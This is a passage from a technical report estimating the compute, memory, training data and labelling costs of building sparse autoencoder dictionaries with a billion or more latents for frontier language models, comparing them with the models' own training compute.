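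Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compare the mixed latents to molecules that later separate into atoms. Under their theory, the Einstein latent might instead combine an Einstein feature with features for scientists and Germany because the dictionary was too small or too sparse to separate them. The theory also suggests that the San Francisco latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary are mixtures that share a general feature for the city, and it predicts that the sparsity penalty in those dictionaries was too high.

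Some evidence suggests that the active count matters as much as size. The smaller dictionaries in the letter test had active counts of 32 or 64, while the two largest had 128. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used 128 throughout, the "a" latent was no longer temporarily lost. But the higher count also lowered the share of persistent latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, from 73% to 59% for the Gemini model and from 69% to 64% for the Nvidia one. A researcher who wants to count atomic features needs the right active count, and there is no established way to find it.

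Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also trained dictionaries far smaller than the feature counts at issue. A billion is about 7,600 times the size of their largest. The "atoms" in their analysis are the latents of that dictionary, and these might split again in a larger one. The features of embedding models may also differ from those in the residual stream of a frontier chat model, and they name residual streams as a natural next test.

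The evidence therefore supports a stable core of common features, but not a definite total. Splitting could eventually stop for common features, such as first letters, but continue indefinitely for rare ones. Even if a definite total m exists, we can't tell from the persistence of features in these dictionaries whether it is a million or a trillion.

### Neurons as an alternative list

A model has a definite number of neurons, about 459,000 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Using them as the units of analysis leaves no reconstruction error and requires no choice of dictionary size. Many researchers turned to dictionaries because they believed each piece of behavior involved too many neurons to follow.

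In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that belief on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and measured how much more likely it was to continue with the correct verb form, "are", than with "is". They then ranked the neurons by their contribution to this difference, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average values.

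About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and setting only those 200 to their average values removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of dictionary latents were no smaller for the same accuracy. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used a layer's output, where the signals of its neurons are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap with latents.

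Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening, weakening or reversing the group's activity changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

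The Sonnet study found contrary evidence. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also found random neurons much harder to interpret than random latents.

Both results can be right, because two hundred neurons can control a choice of verb without each representing one concept, and a latent in the residual stream can reflect the combined output of many neurons. The measures also differ. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron's positive and negative sides separately, while a correlation with the whole neuron will be low if only one side matches the latent.

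Concepts are still hard to count because neurons can work in combination, and those of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need a principled way to group them. Deciding which groups count as separate concepts again requires choosing a level of detail.

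### Which figures need a definite number?

Without something like the atomic theory or a stated level of detail, nobody could check Amodei's "billion or more concepts", even with complete access to the model. Olah's estimate is easier to interpret because it comes with a level of detail, one feature for each street, park or business the model knows about.

OpenAI's "billions or trillions" refers to n, the size of a dictionary, so the figure can make sense even if m doesn't exist. It only requires a standard for when a dictionary is good enough. Reconstruction error is one option, since the formula fitted to GPT-4 predicts how that error falls as n grows. The cost of a larger dictionary also depends on n, so researchers can calculate it without knowing how many features the model really has.

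## What would a billion-feature dictionary of one layer cost?

The cost of training a dictionary depends mainly on the layer's dimension d, the number of latents n and the number of training tokens T. Here n is a billion, and a guess at d is probably right to within a factor of about two. T is harder to estimate, because the largest dictionaries in the 2024 papers had only tens of millions of latents.

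### The arithmetic for one token

Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder direction of d numbers each, so a dictionary has about 2dn parameters.

Encoding a token takes one dot product per latent. Each dot product takes d multiplications and about as many additions, so n of them take about 2dn FLOP. In a straightforward implementation, training on one token takes six operations of that size. Encoding and decoding account for one each, and working out how to adjust the parameters accounts for the other four. Training on T tokens then costs

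dense cost ≈ 6 × 2dn × T = 12dnT FLOP

Most of this work consists of multiplying by zero. If 100 latents out of a billion are active on a token, the decoder has to add up only 100 directions, and training has to adjust only the vectors of those 100 latents. Gao and colleagues wrote software for OpenAI's dictionaries that skips the zeros everywhere except in the encoding step. The encoder still has to compute all n dot products to find out which latents are active. When n is much larger than the active count k, the total falls to about

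sparse cost ≈ 2dnT FLOP

The sixfold saving is a theoretical maximum, but Gao and colleagues found that encoding took up much of the computation in practice. Their extra training objective to prevent dead latents added about 10% to the computation.

### How many tokens does a larger dictionary need?

Templeton and colleagues argue that the number of training tokens, T, should grow in proportion to the number of latents, n, if a feature has to appear a fixed number of times for a dictionary to learn it. In their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, a concept with a frequency of roughly 1/n had a 50% chance of having its own latent, where n counts only alive latents. A feature at that frequency appears about T/n times in training. A dictionary with ten times as many latents reaches features that are ten times rarer, so it needs ten times as many tokens for them to appear equally often. Because both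 n and T rise tenfold, the cost rises a hundredfold.

Gao and colleagues measured slower growth in the number of training tokens needed. They trained dictionaries of different sizes until the reconstruction error had almost stopped falling. For a dictionary with n latents, the number of tokens this took grew as about n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for the smallest GPT-2. With an exponent of 0.65, ten times as many latents need 4.5 times as many tokens, so training takes 45 times as much compute.

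The paper describes its fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because it tested few learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) and the number of tokens, T, depends on the learning rate. The largest rate that worked fell as 1/√n, so part of the growth in T may come from larger dictionaries having to learn in smaller steps.

Gao and colleagues also point out that the trend must eventually break, since the number of tokens each latent can learn from approaches zero if T keeps growing more slowly than n. The exponent may be too low for rare features well before then, because it describes reconstruction error, which depends mostly on common features. The error can level off while the rarest latents are still far from their final directions.

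Newer evidence favors proportional growth, at least for the amount of distinct data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They held the total amount of training fixed but varied how many distinct activations it included, repeating a small set many times or a large set a few times. In the longest runs, which had 1.28 billion training tokens including repeats, quality stopped improving noticeably at these amounts of distinct data:

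| Latents | Distinct activations needed | Per latent |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20–40 million | 1,200–2,400 |
| 32,000 | 40–80 million | 1,200–2,400 |
| 64,000 | 80–160 million | 1,200–2,400 |
| 128,000 | 160–320 million | 1,200–2,400 |

The ranges are wide because Koriagin and colleagues doubled the data from one test to the next. They counted a dictionary as good enough if its explained variance was within half a percentage point of the best result. Halving that tolerance doubled the data needed in some of their other runs.

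OpenAI's largest GPT-4 dictionary had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 per latent, just above this range. The match is partly luck, since the models and the numbers of active latents differ. A billion-feature dictionary would be about 7,600 times the size of Koriagin and colleagues' largest, so applying the proportional rule to it is still a very long extrapolation.

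A dictionary can have enough distinct data and still need more training. Koriagin and colleagues' 128,000-latent dictionary explained at best 67.3% of the variance after 128 million training tokens, 71.1% after 640 million and 72.0% after 1.28 billion. It was still improving at nearly 10,000 tokens per latent, counting repeats. Anthropic used about 6,250 tokens per latent for dictionaries of similar size in its April 2024 tests on small models.

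OpenAI's 2,500 was modest by these standards. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the compute to train the 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence.

### How much does extra compute improve a dictionary?

Researchers can also fix the amount of compute and look for the dictionary with the lowest training loss. Anthropic did this in April 2024 with a four-layer language model, varying the number of latents and training steps. Templeton and colleagues used a similar analysis to decide how long to train their largest Sonnet dictionary. They found that loss falls roughly as a power of compute, and that as compute increases, the best number of latents grows somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

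Under this policy, larger dictionaries get fewer tokens per latent, which conflicts with the proportional rule from the same paper. The policy is meant to minimize loss for a given budget, and the dictionary that does so may have many poorly trained rare latents. The proportional rule is meant to ensure that the dictionary learns each feature.

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula

L = 0.09 + 0.056/C^0.084

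where L is the reconstruction error as a share of the variance and C is the compute spent on the dictionary as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The exponent is small, so progress is slow. Halving the part of the error above 9% takes about 3,800 times as much compute. If C were 1, the error would still be 14.6%, but the fit covers values of C only up to about one hundred-thousandth.

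The formula levels off at 9%, whereas the one Gao and colleagues fitted to converged dictionaries levels off at 17.7% when k = 128. The two fits may be for different numbers of active features, but the gap is another reason not to extrapolate either very far.

Error can fall faster with added compute on simpler data. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on an OpenAI model's embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. The exponents relating error to compute were between 0.11 and 0.16, so halving the error took roughly 75 to 550 times as much compute. These figures are weak evidence about a frontier model because the fits did not include a minimum error and the three dictionaries they focused on each had fewer than 10,000 latents.

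Gao and colleagues call the fixed-budget approach "arguably unprincipled" for dictionaries, because researchers want the latents rather than the reconstructions. A larger dictionary can more easily reach a lower reconstruction error even if its latents are no better. The number of tokens to convergence is the more relevant guide to the cost of a complete dictionary.

### A billion latents, and a trillion

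Suppose the layer has d = 10,000 dimensions. A dictionary with a billion latents has 2 × 10,000 × 10⁹ parameters, or 20 trillion. Training it takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per token with sparse updates and 1.2 × 10¹⁴ without them.

The only public starting point for T at a comparable scale is OpenAI's use of 40 billion tokens to train 16 million latents. A billion latents is 62.5 times as many. If T grows with the measured exponent of 0.65, it rises by a factor of 62.5^0.65, or about 14.7, to 0.59 trillion tokens. If T grows in proportion to the number of latents, it rises to 2.5 trillion. The table applies the same steps to a trillion latents, the top of the range that OpenAI suggested.

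| Latents | How tokens grow | Tokens | FLOP with sparse updates | FLOP with dense updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | starting point | 40 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10²² |
| 1 billion | exponent 0.65 | 0.59 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 billion | proportional | 2.5 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 trillion | exponent 0.65 | 52 trillion | 1 × 10³⁰ | 6.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 trillion | proportional | 2,500 trillion | 5 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³² |

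If an AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the billion-latent dictionary would take about 930 chip-years with the measured exponent and about 4,000 with proportional growth, both with sparse updates. Ten thousand chips could do the 4,000 chip-years of work in about five months. The trillion-latent dictionary would take at least 80 million chip-years.

Several of the inputs are assumptions:

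- OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish d for their frontier models. The cost is proportional to d, so it halves if d is 5,000 and doubles if d is 20,000.
- The 40 billion tokens were the budget of a single run that stopped early, and no one has shown that this is the right amount. If each latent needed 10,000 tokens, a billion latents would take 10 trillion tokens and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with sparse updates.
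- The calculation treats every latent as useful. If 65% were dead, as in the largest Sonnet dictionary, it would take nearly 2.9 billion latents to get a billion alive ones. The cost would be nearly three times as high even with the same number of tokens.
- The sparse figures assume that the software achieves the whole sixfold saving.

Together, the first three could easily change the answer by a factor of ten, and most of the likely errors make the estimate too low. A reasonable estimate for one layer is 10²⁵ to a few times 10²⁶ FLOP.

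### Memory and storage

During training, the chips have to hold more than the parameters. A common allowance is 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for a working copy, 2 for the latest adjustment, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that guide later adjustments. For 20 trillion parameters, that is 320 terabytes. Gao and colleagues also kept a running average of the parameters, which would add 80 terabytes at 4 bytes per parameter.

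With 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, 320 terabytes would fill about 1,700 chips. This isn't a serious obstacle for a company that trains frontier models, but dividing the work among the chips is awkward. Developers often split a large language model by layer, so that each group of chips handles a few layers. A dictionary has only two layers, so Gao and colleagues had to split it by latent.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes a 16-million-latent dictionary divided into 512 parts. Finding the k strongest latents for each token required comparing the strongest ones from every part. A billion latents would need 32,000 parts of the same size.

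The encoder's output also takes up a lot of memory. Gao and colleagues processed 131,072 tokens at a time in most of their experiments. With a billion latents, that many tokens would produce 1.3 × 10¹⁴ readings, or about 260 terabytes at 2 bytes each. The software would have to work through them in smaller pieces and keep only the strongest readings.

A trillion-latent dictionary would multiply these requirements by a thousand. Its parameters alone would need 320 petabytes of memory during training, enough to fill about 1.7 million of the same chips.

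Activations can take up even more space than the dictionary. With d = 10,000 and 2 bytes per number, one token's activations at one layer take up 20 kilobytes. Storing activations for the billion-latent dictionary would take 12 petabytes for 0.59 trillion tokens or 50 petabytes for 2.5 trillion. If the larger token count grew in proportion to the number of latents, a trillion-latent dictionary would need 50 exabytes.

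Actual projects have been far smaller. Anthropic had 100 terabytes of activations (100 billion activations of 1 kilobyte each) by the time it was working on its 2023 dictionaries for a very small model, according to its post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. These took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token.

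Stored activations also have to be shuffled, so that the dictionary doesn't learn patterns that come only from the order of the text. Anthropic first did this with jobs that each read the whole dataset, which eventually took days. Its newer method splits the data into smaller and smaller random piles until each pile fits in one machine's memory. In Anthropic's example, each pass makes the piles a hundred times smaller. Three passes can shuffle 1 petabyte and four can shuffle 100 petabytes, so the billion-latent dictionary would need four.

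Repeating a smaller set of activations reduces storage. Koriagin and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in their recommended settings, with almost no loss of quality. The saving would probably be smaller for a huge dictionary, because each doubling of dictionary size reduced the number of useful repeats by about 31%. If that trend continued from 128,000 latents to a billion, the number would fall by another factor of about 110, and repeated data would be almost useless.

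A developer could avoid most of the storage by running the language model during dictionary training and discarding each activation after use. Goodfire collected activations at 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight chips. At that rate, 2.5 trillion tokens would take about 45 chip-years, roughly 1% of the 4,000 chip-years for training the dictionary itself. Running the language model can take more compute than training a small dictionary, but this dictionary has 20 trillion parameters, so the encoder's arithmetic would remain the largest use of compute.

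### Rare features and the supply of text

Even if computation were free, a dictionary could learn a feature only from text that contains it. A feature present on one token in a billion appears about 1,000 times in a trillion tokens, regardless of hardware cost or encoder quality.

Koriagin and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a feature is missing from the training data altogether. If the feature is present on a fraction p of tokens and the data has U independent tokens, the chance is

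(1 − p)^U

If p is one in a billion, a feature has a 37% chance of being absent from a billion tokens and a 0.7% chance of being absent from five billion. Repeating the data doesn't help if the feature isn't in it. The formula also slightly underestimates the chance of absence, because tokens aren't independent. For example, 1,000 mentions of a coffee shop may come from only a few hundred reviews, some of which may be near copies of one another.

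A dictionary is unlikely to learn a feature from only one or two appearances. If the rule of about 2,500 tokens per latent holds, and the rarest features in a dictionary of n latents appear in about 1 of every n tokens, those features need about 2,500 appearances each. This estimate is indirect, because neither Gao and colleagues nor Koriagin and colleagues measured how many examples a dictionary needs to learn a particular rare feature.

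By the same rule, a training corpus of ten trillion tokens has enough text for about four billion latents, which is more than a billion-latent dictionary needs. A trillion-latent dictionary would need 250 times as much text as the corpus contains, and repeating the corpus would add nothing new.

The measured exponent may not offer a way around this. It gives only 52 trillion tokens for a trillion latents, but that is 52 tokens per latent, far below any ratio that Gao and colleagues or Koriagin and colleagues tested. A feature that occurs once per trillion tokens would appear about ten times in the ten-trillion-token corpus. The language model learned from the same text, so it too would have seen the feature only about ten times and may not have learned it.

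A larger problem is that the model may need fewer examples to learn a feature than the dictionary needs to find it. In the Zipf calculation with s = 1, about 470 million named things have at least 1,000 mentions in ten trillion tokens, but only about 190 million have at least 2,500. If 1,000 mentions are enough for the model and the dictionary needs 2,500, about 280 million of them could have features that no dictionary trained on the same text would find. This is a version of Olah's "dark matter" caused by a shortage of examples rather than of compute.

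Current training methods would miss many rare features even with enough text. Gao and colleagues used an objective to revive dead latents, which typically applied to any latent that hadn't fired for 10 million tokens. Even a perfect latent for a feature that appears once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of not firing over that span, so training would keep pulling it away from its feature. Gao and colleagues describe one activation in 10 million tokens as "in some sense the minimum density" for their latents, although the pull may be weak enough to allow latents that fire less often.

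Raising the limit to several billion tokens would protect the rare latents, but truly dead ones would go unnoticed for much longer. In a run of 0.59 trillion tokens, a limit of 10 billion would allow fewer than 60 rounds of detection and repair.

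## Would a dictionary of the whole model cost more than the model?

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues wrote that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They considered this untenable and called for far more efficient algorithms. Anthropic called a full set of features "cost-prohibitive" in its announcement of the paper, and wrote that the computation would "vastly exceed" that used to train the model.

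The claim covers every layer of the model and applies to the methods of early 2024. Neither text includes a calculation. Whether the claim is true depends on how many features the Sonnet dictionaries missed.

### The claim for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic has not disclosed Sonnet's size or training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the same family, took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It inferred this from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Sonnet was smaller and probably took less compute, so using Opus for comparison probably understates the dictionaries' compute relative to Sonnet's.

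Suppose that Sonnet has 50 layers with d = 5,000 and that each layer needs its own dictionary. The low figures in the table are for sparse updates and a number of training tokens that grows as a power law with exponent 0.65. The high figures are for dense updates and 2,500 training tokens per latent.

| Latents per layer | Cost of all 50 dictionaries, relative to training Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|
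| 12 million | 1–7% |
| 120 million | 0.6–7 times |
| 1.2 billion | 25–680 times |

The first row is the number of alive latents in Anthropic's largest Sonnet dictionary. If the true number of features per layer is a hundred times higher, as Olah's San Francisco argument implies, Anthropic's claim is right by a wide margin. If it is only ten times higher, dictionaries trained with dense updates would cost 3 to 7 times as much as the model, while dictionaries trained with sparse updates would cost about the same as the model. OpenAI published its sparse method two weeks after Anthropic made the claim.

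### The break-even size for newer models

Developers have since trained models with much more compute, so a dictionary of a given size takes a smaller share of the compute used to train the model. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times its estimate for Claude 3 Opus.

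We can work out how large the dictionaries could be before they cost as much as the model. With sparse updates and 2,500 tokens per latent, dictionaries of n latents for each of ℓ layers cost

ℓ × 2dn × 2,500n = 5,000ℓdn² FLOP

If training the model took C FLOP, the two costs are equal when

n = √(C / (5,000ℓd))

For one layer with d = 10,000 and Grok 4's training compute, the break-even size n is √10¹⁹, or about 3.2 billion latents. For 100 layers, each dictionary gets a hundredth of the compute, so n is ten times smaller, about 320 million. If the number of tokens grows more slowly, with an exponent of 0.65, the break-even sizes are 9.7 billion latents for one layer and 600 million for each of 100 layers.

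A billion-latent dictionary of a single layer would cost 2–10% as much as training Grok 4, while 100 such dictionaries would cost 2.4 to 10 times as much. With a trillion latents, the top of OpenAI's range, a dictionary of even one layer would cost 2,000 to 100,000 times as much as the model.

Grok 4 is a favorable comparison, because some of the strongest models took less compute to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier.

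*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure also covers the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov guesses that a larger Anthropic model, whose pretraining the company has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

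The table shows the break-even number of latents per layer for each of these amounts of compute, with d = 10,000 and sparse updates throughout.

| Model's training compute (FLOP) | One layer, exponent 0.65 | One layer, proportional tokens | Each of 100 layers, exponent 0.65 | Each of 100 layers, proportional tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4) | 1.4 billion | 650 million | 87 million | 65 million |
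| 10²⁶ (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 3.7 billion | 1.4 billion | 220 million | 140 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 9.7 billion | 3.2 billion | 600 million | 320 million |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ (Nesov's guess for a 2027 model) | 19 billion | 5.5 billion | 1.2 billion | 550 million |

Dense updates would make every figure 2.4 to 3 times smaller. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 billion-latent dictionaries would cost 12 to 50 times as much as the model even with sparse updates.

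The break-even sizes in the lower rows may be too large. A standard 100-layer model with d = 10,000 has about 120 billion parameters, and it would have to train on about 700 trillion tokens to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in pretraining. A model that took that much compute is probably larger, unless much of the compute went into reinforcement learning. With proportional tokens, raising d to 20,000 would make the break-even sizes about 30% smaller.

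If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and nothing else changed, the break-even size would rise by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7 each year. But larger models probably have more features. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. An algorithm that lets a model learn more from the same compute could add features without raising the training cost, which would make a complete dictionary more expensive relative to the model.

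### Does every layer need its own dictionary?

Multiplying the cost by 100 assumes that the dictionary for layer 41 has to learn everything the dictionary for layer 40 learned. The resulting estimate is probably too high, because each layer leaves most of the residual stream unchanged and many features persist from one layer to the next.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025, *Gemma Scope 2*) ran into this repetition when they built dictionaries that span several layers. They first combined latents from single-layer dictionaries, but many of the latents they chose stood for roughly the same concept in different layers. They then went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent, they crossed off the most similar latent in every later layer. This gave them a much wider range of concepts.

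The opposite problem is that a single feature can be spread over several layers, which Templeton and colleagues call *cross-layer superposition*. Computing a feature in the 17th layer rather than the 18th makes little difference in training, so each layer may compute part of it. A dictionary of the residual stream at one middle layer is therefore a poor substitute for a dictionary of the whole model, because it can capture the sum of what earlier layers contributed but misses whatever later layers add.

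A *crosscoder* is a dictionary that deals with both problems by rebuilding the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer it helps rebuild. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature persists through 60 layers, a crosscoder can represent it with one latent, while separate dictionaries for each layer need 60. In the *weakly causal* version that McDougall and colleagues use, each latent is computed from the activations at one layer and helps rebuild that layer and later ones, so the reconstruction of a layer can't use information from later layers.

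A *transcoder* takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts the neurons' combined output, so its latents stand in for the layer's computation. A *cross-layer transcoder* does this for the whole model, and each latent can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and every later one. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders to trace how features in early layers produce features in later layers.

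How much computation a crosscoder saves depends on its encoder. If each latent takes input from all 100 layers, the encoder needs 100 times as much arithmetic per latent, which cancels the saving from having fewer latents. If each latent takes input from only one layer, the encoder still needs about 2dn FLOP per token, where n is now the number of distinct features in the whole model.

Suppose that every layer has a billion features and that each feature lasts for ten layers. The 100 layers then have ten billion distinct features among them. If 2.5 trillion tokens are still enough, because each feature is as common as before, a weakly causal crosscoder with ten billion latents would cost

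2 × 10,000 × 10¹⁰ × 2.5 × 10¹² = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That matches the training compute of Grok 4 and is a tenth of the compute needed for 100 separate dictionaries. If every feature lasted through all 100 layers, the crosscoder would need only a billion latents and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as for one layer. If no feature lasted beyond one layer, the crosscoder would save no compute. No one has measured how many layers a typical feature lasts in a frontier model, and this unknown alone could change the compute needed by up to a factor of 100.

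Memory would be a bigger obstacle for a dictionary of the whole model than for single-layer dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues report that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, because each latent needs a decoder direction for every later layer. Without special software, the amount of computation grows at the same rate. They used a version of OpenAI's sparse method to make computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and they split the decoder's parameters across many chips.

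Even the smallest case, a crosscoder with a billion latents for the whole model, would need about 8 petabytes of memory to train. If the latents are spread evenly over 100 layers, each latent has about 50 decoder directions on average. With d = 10,000, the crosscoder has about 515 trillion parameters, and training typically needs 16 bytes for each. The total would fill about 43,000 chips with 192 gigabytes each, compared with about 1,700 chips for a billion-latent dictionary of one layer.

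Published multi-layer dictionaries are tiny by comparison. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on all five of the project's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Each crosscoder covers four layers, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, and has between 64,000 and 1 million latents. The team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 256,000 or 512,000 latents in total. The larger of those two models has 1 billion parameters and 26 layers, so even its 512,000-latent transcoder averages only about 20,000 latents per layer.

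They describe multi-layer dictionaries as much more costly to train than single-layer ones, even with the sparse method, so they started from single-layer dictionaries they had already trained. Anthropic has gone further, describing in 2025 a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model.

### What real projects have covered

Researchers have so far had to choose between large dictionaries and wide coverage. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 has 16 million latents but covers only one layer. If GPT-4's d is about 10,000, training the dictionary with sparse updates took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 0.06% of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 itself.

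Gemma Scope is the best-documented attempt at wide coverage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for selected layers of the 27B model. A sublayer is part of a layer, such as its neurons. The paper gives the high cost of a comprehensive set as a reason few researchers outside companies had worked with one.

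Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that Gemma Scope took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting compute for the larger model whose outputs Gemma learned from. Google trained the 9B model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Gemma Scope therefore took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. This is about five times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, although the Gemma models are far smaller than GPT-4.

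The project also stored about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations. A billion-latent dictionary of one layer would need 12 to 50 petabytes, so a large company has already managed storage on that scale.

A comparison with the cost of training a single model layer helps explain why even modest dictionaries took 15%. In a standard design, a layer has about 12d² parameters, so training it takes about 72d² FLOP per token. A dictionary with sparse updates takes 2dn. The two are equal when

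n = 36d

Gemma 2 9B has d = 3,584, so a dictionary with about 130,000 latents takes as much compute per token to train as the layer it describes. Gemma Scope has several dictionaries for each layer, but training them all took far less compute than training the model because Google used far fewer tokens for each dictionary. For a frontier model with d = 10,000, the compute per token is equal at 360,000 latents. A billion-latent dictionary takes about 2,800 times as much compute per token as the layer, so training it would take less compute in total only if it needed less than 1/2,800 as many tokens as the model.

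The same comparison holds for a whole model with a separate dictionary for each layer, because adding layers increases the training compute for the dictionaries and the model by the same factor. The ratio between the two depends on how many latents each layer needs relative to d, and how many training tokens the dictionaries need relative to the model.

Later collections extended this coverage to other models. Llama Scope, released in 2024, has 256 dictionaries for the layers and sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,000 and 256,000 latents at three places in every layer of all five Gemma 3 models. They also trained dictionaries with 1 million latents, but only for the residual stream at four layers of each model.

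The largest of those models has 27 billion parameters and 62 layers, and its 256,000-latent dictionaries of the residual stream add up to about 16 million latents. That is about the size of OpenAI's single dictionary for GPT-4, but many of the 16 million probably repeat the same features in different layers.

These dictionaries would have to be about 3,800 times larger to reach a billion latents per layer. If the number of training tokens grew in proportion, the compute needed to train each one would rise by a factor of about 15 million. No published project has come close to testing Anthropic's claim directly. Gemma Scope shows that covering every layer is feasible when the dictionaries are small, so the main obstacle is the number of latents rather than the number of layers.

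### The cost of running a dictionary

Using a trained dictionary also takes compute. With a billion latents and d = 10,000, encoding one token takes about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Reading one layer would therefore take 100 times as much compute as running the model, and reading 100 layers, each with its own dictionary, would take 10,000 times as much.

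The ratio is smaller for larger models. In the thread backslashN started, Nesov's revised guess is that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. If that is right and d is still 10,000, reading one layer would take about 22 times as much compute as running the model.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could read one layer at 20 tokens per second. A 1,000-token conversation would take 50 seconds of chip time for one layer and about 83 minutes for 100 layers. Researchers could easily do this for a few thousand conversations they want to study closely.

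Using the dictionary to monitor everything a popular model reads and writes would take far too much compute, but a company could check a sample. Applying it to one layer on one token in 10,000 would add about 1% to the compute for running the 100-billion-parameter model. A feature active on one token in a billion would then appear in the sample only about once for every 10 trillion tokens the model processes, so the sample would miss nearly every appearance of the rare features that make a billion-latent dictionary necessary.

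The dictionary also has to stay in memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, a one-layer dictionary with 20 trillion parameters takes up 40 terabytes, which would require about 210 chips that hold 192 gigabytes each. A hundred of these dictionaries would require about 21,000.

### The cost of labelling the latents

After training, someone still has to find out what each latent stands for. Researchers usually automate this by showing a language model some texts on which the latent fires and asking it for a short description. They can then check the description against other texts.

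For a rough estimate, suppose the labelling model reads 20 excerpts of 100 tokens for each latent and writes a 100-token description. That makes 2,100 tokens per latent, or 2.1 trillion for a billion latents. A labelling model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1–4% of the compute for training the dictionary. At $1 per million tokens, the labels would cost $2.1 million. Labelling 100 separate dictionaries would cost $210 million, much of it spent on labelling the same features again.

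Finding the excerpts need not add much compute. A feature present on one token in a billion appears about 20 times in 20 billion tokens, and encoding those tokens takes another 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer could skip this step by recording where each latent fires during the last part of training.

Checking the labels thoroughly would cost far more. For four latents from the Sonnet dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 examples of each latent's activity matched its description. The strongest activations nearly always matched, while weaker ones matched less well. If each example were 100 tokens long, rating a billion latents this way would take 100 trillion tokens. With the same labelling model and price, that would require 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much compute as training the dictionary, and cost $100 million.

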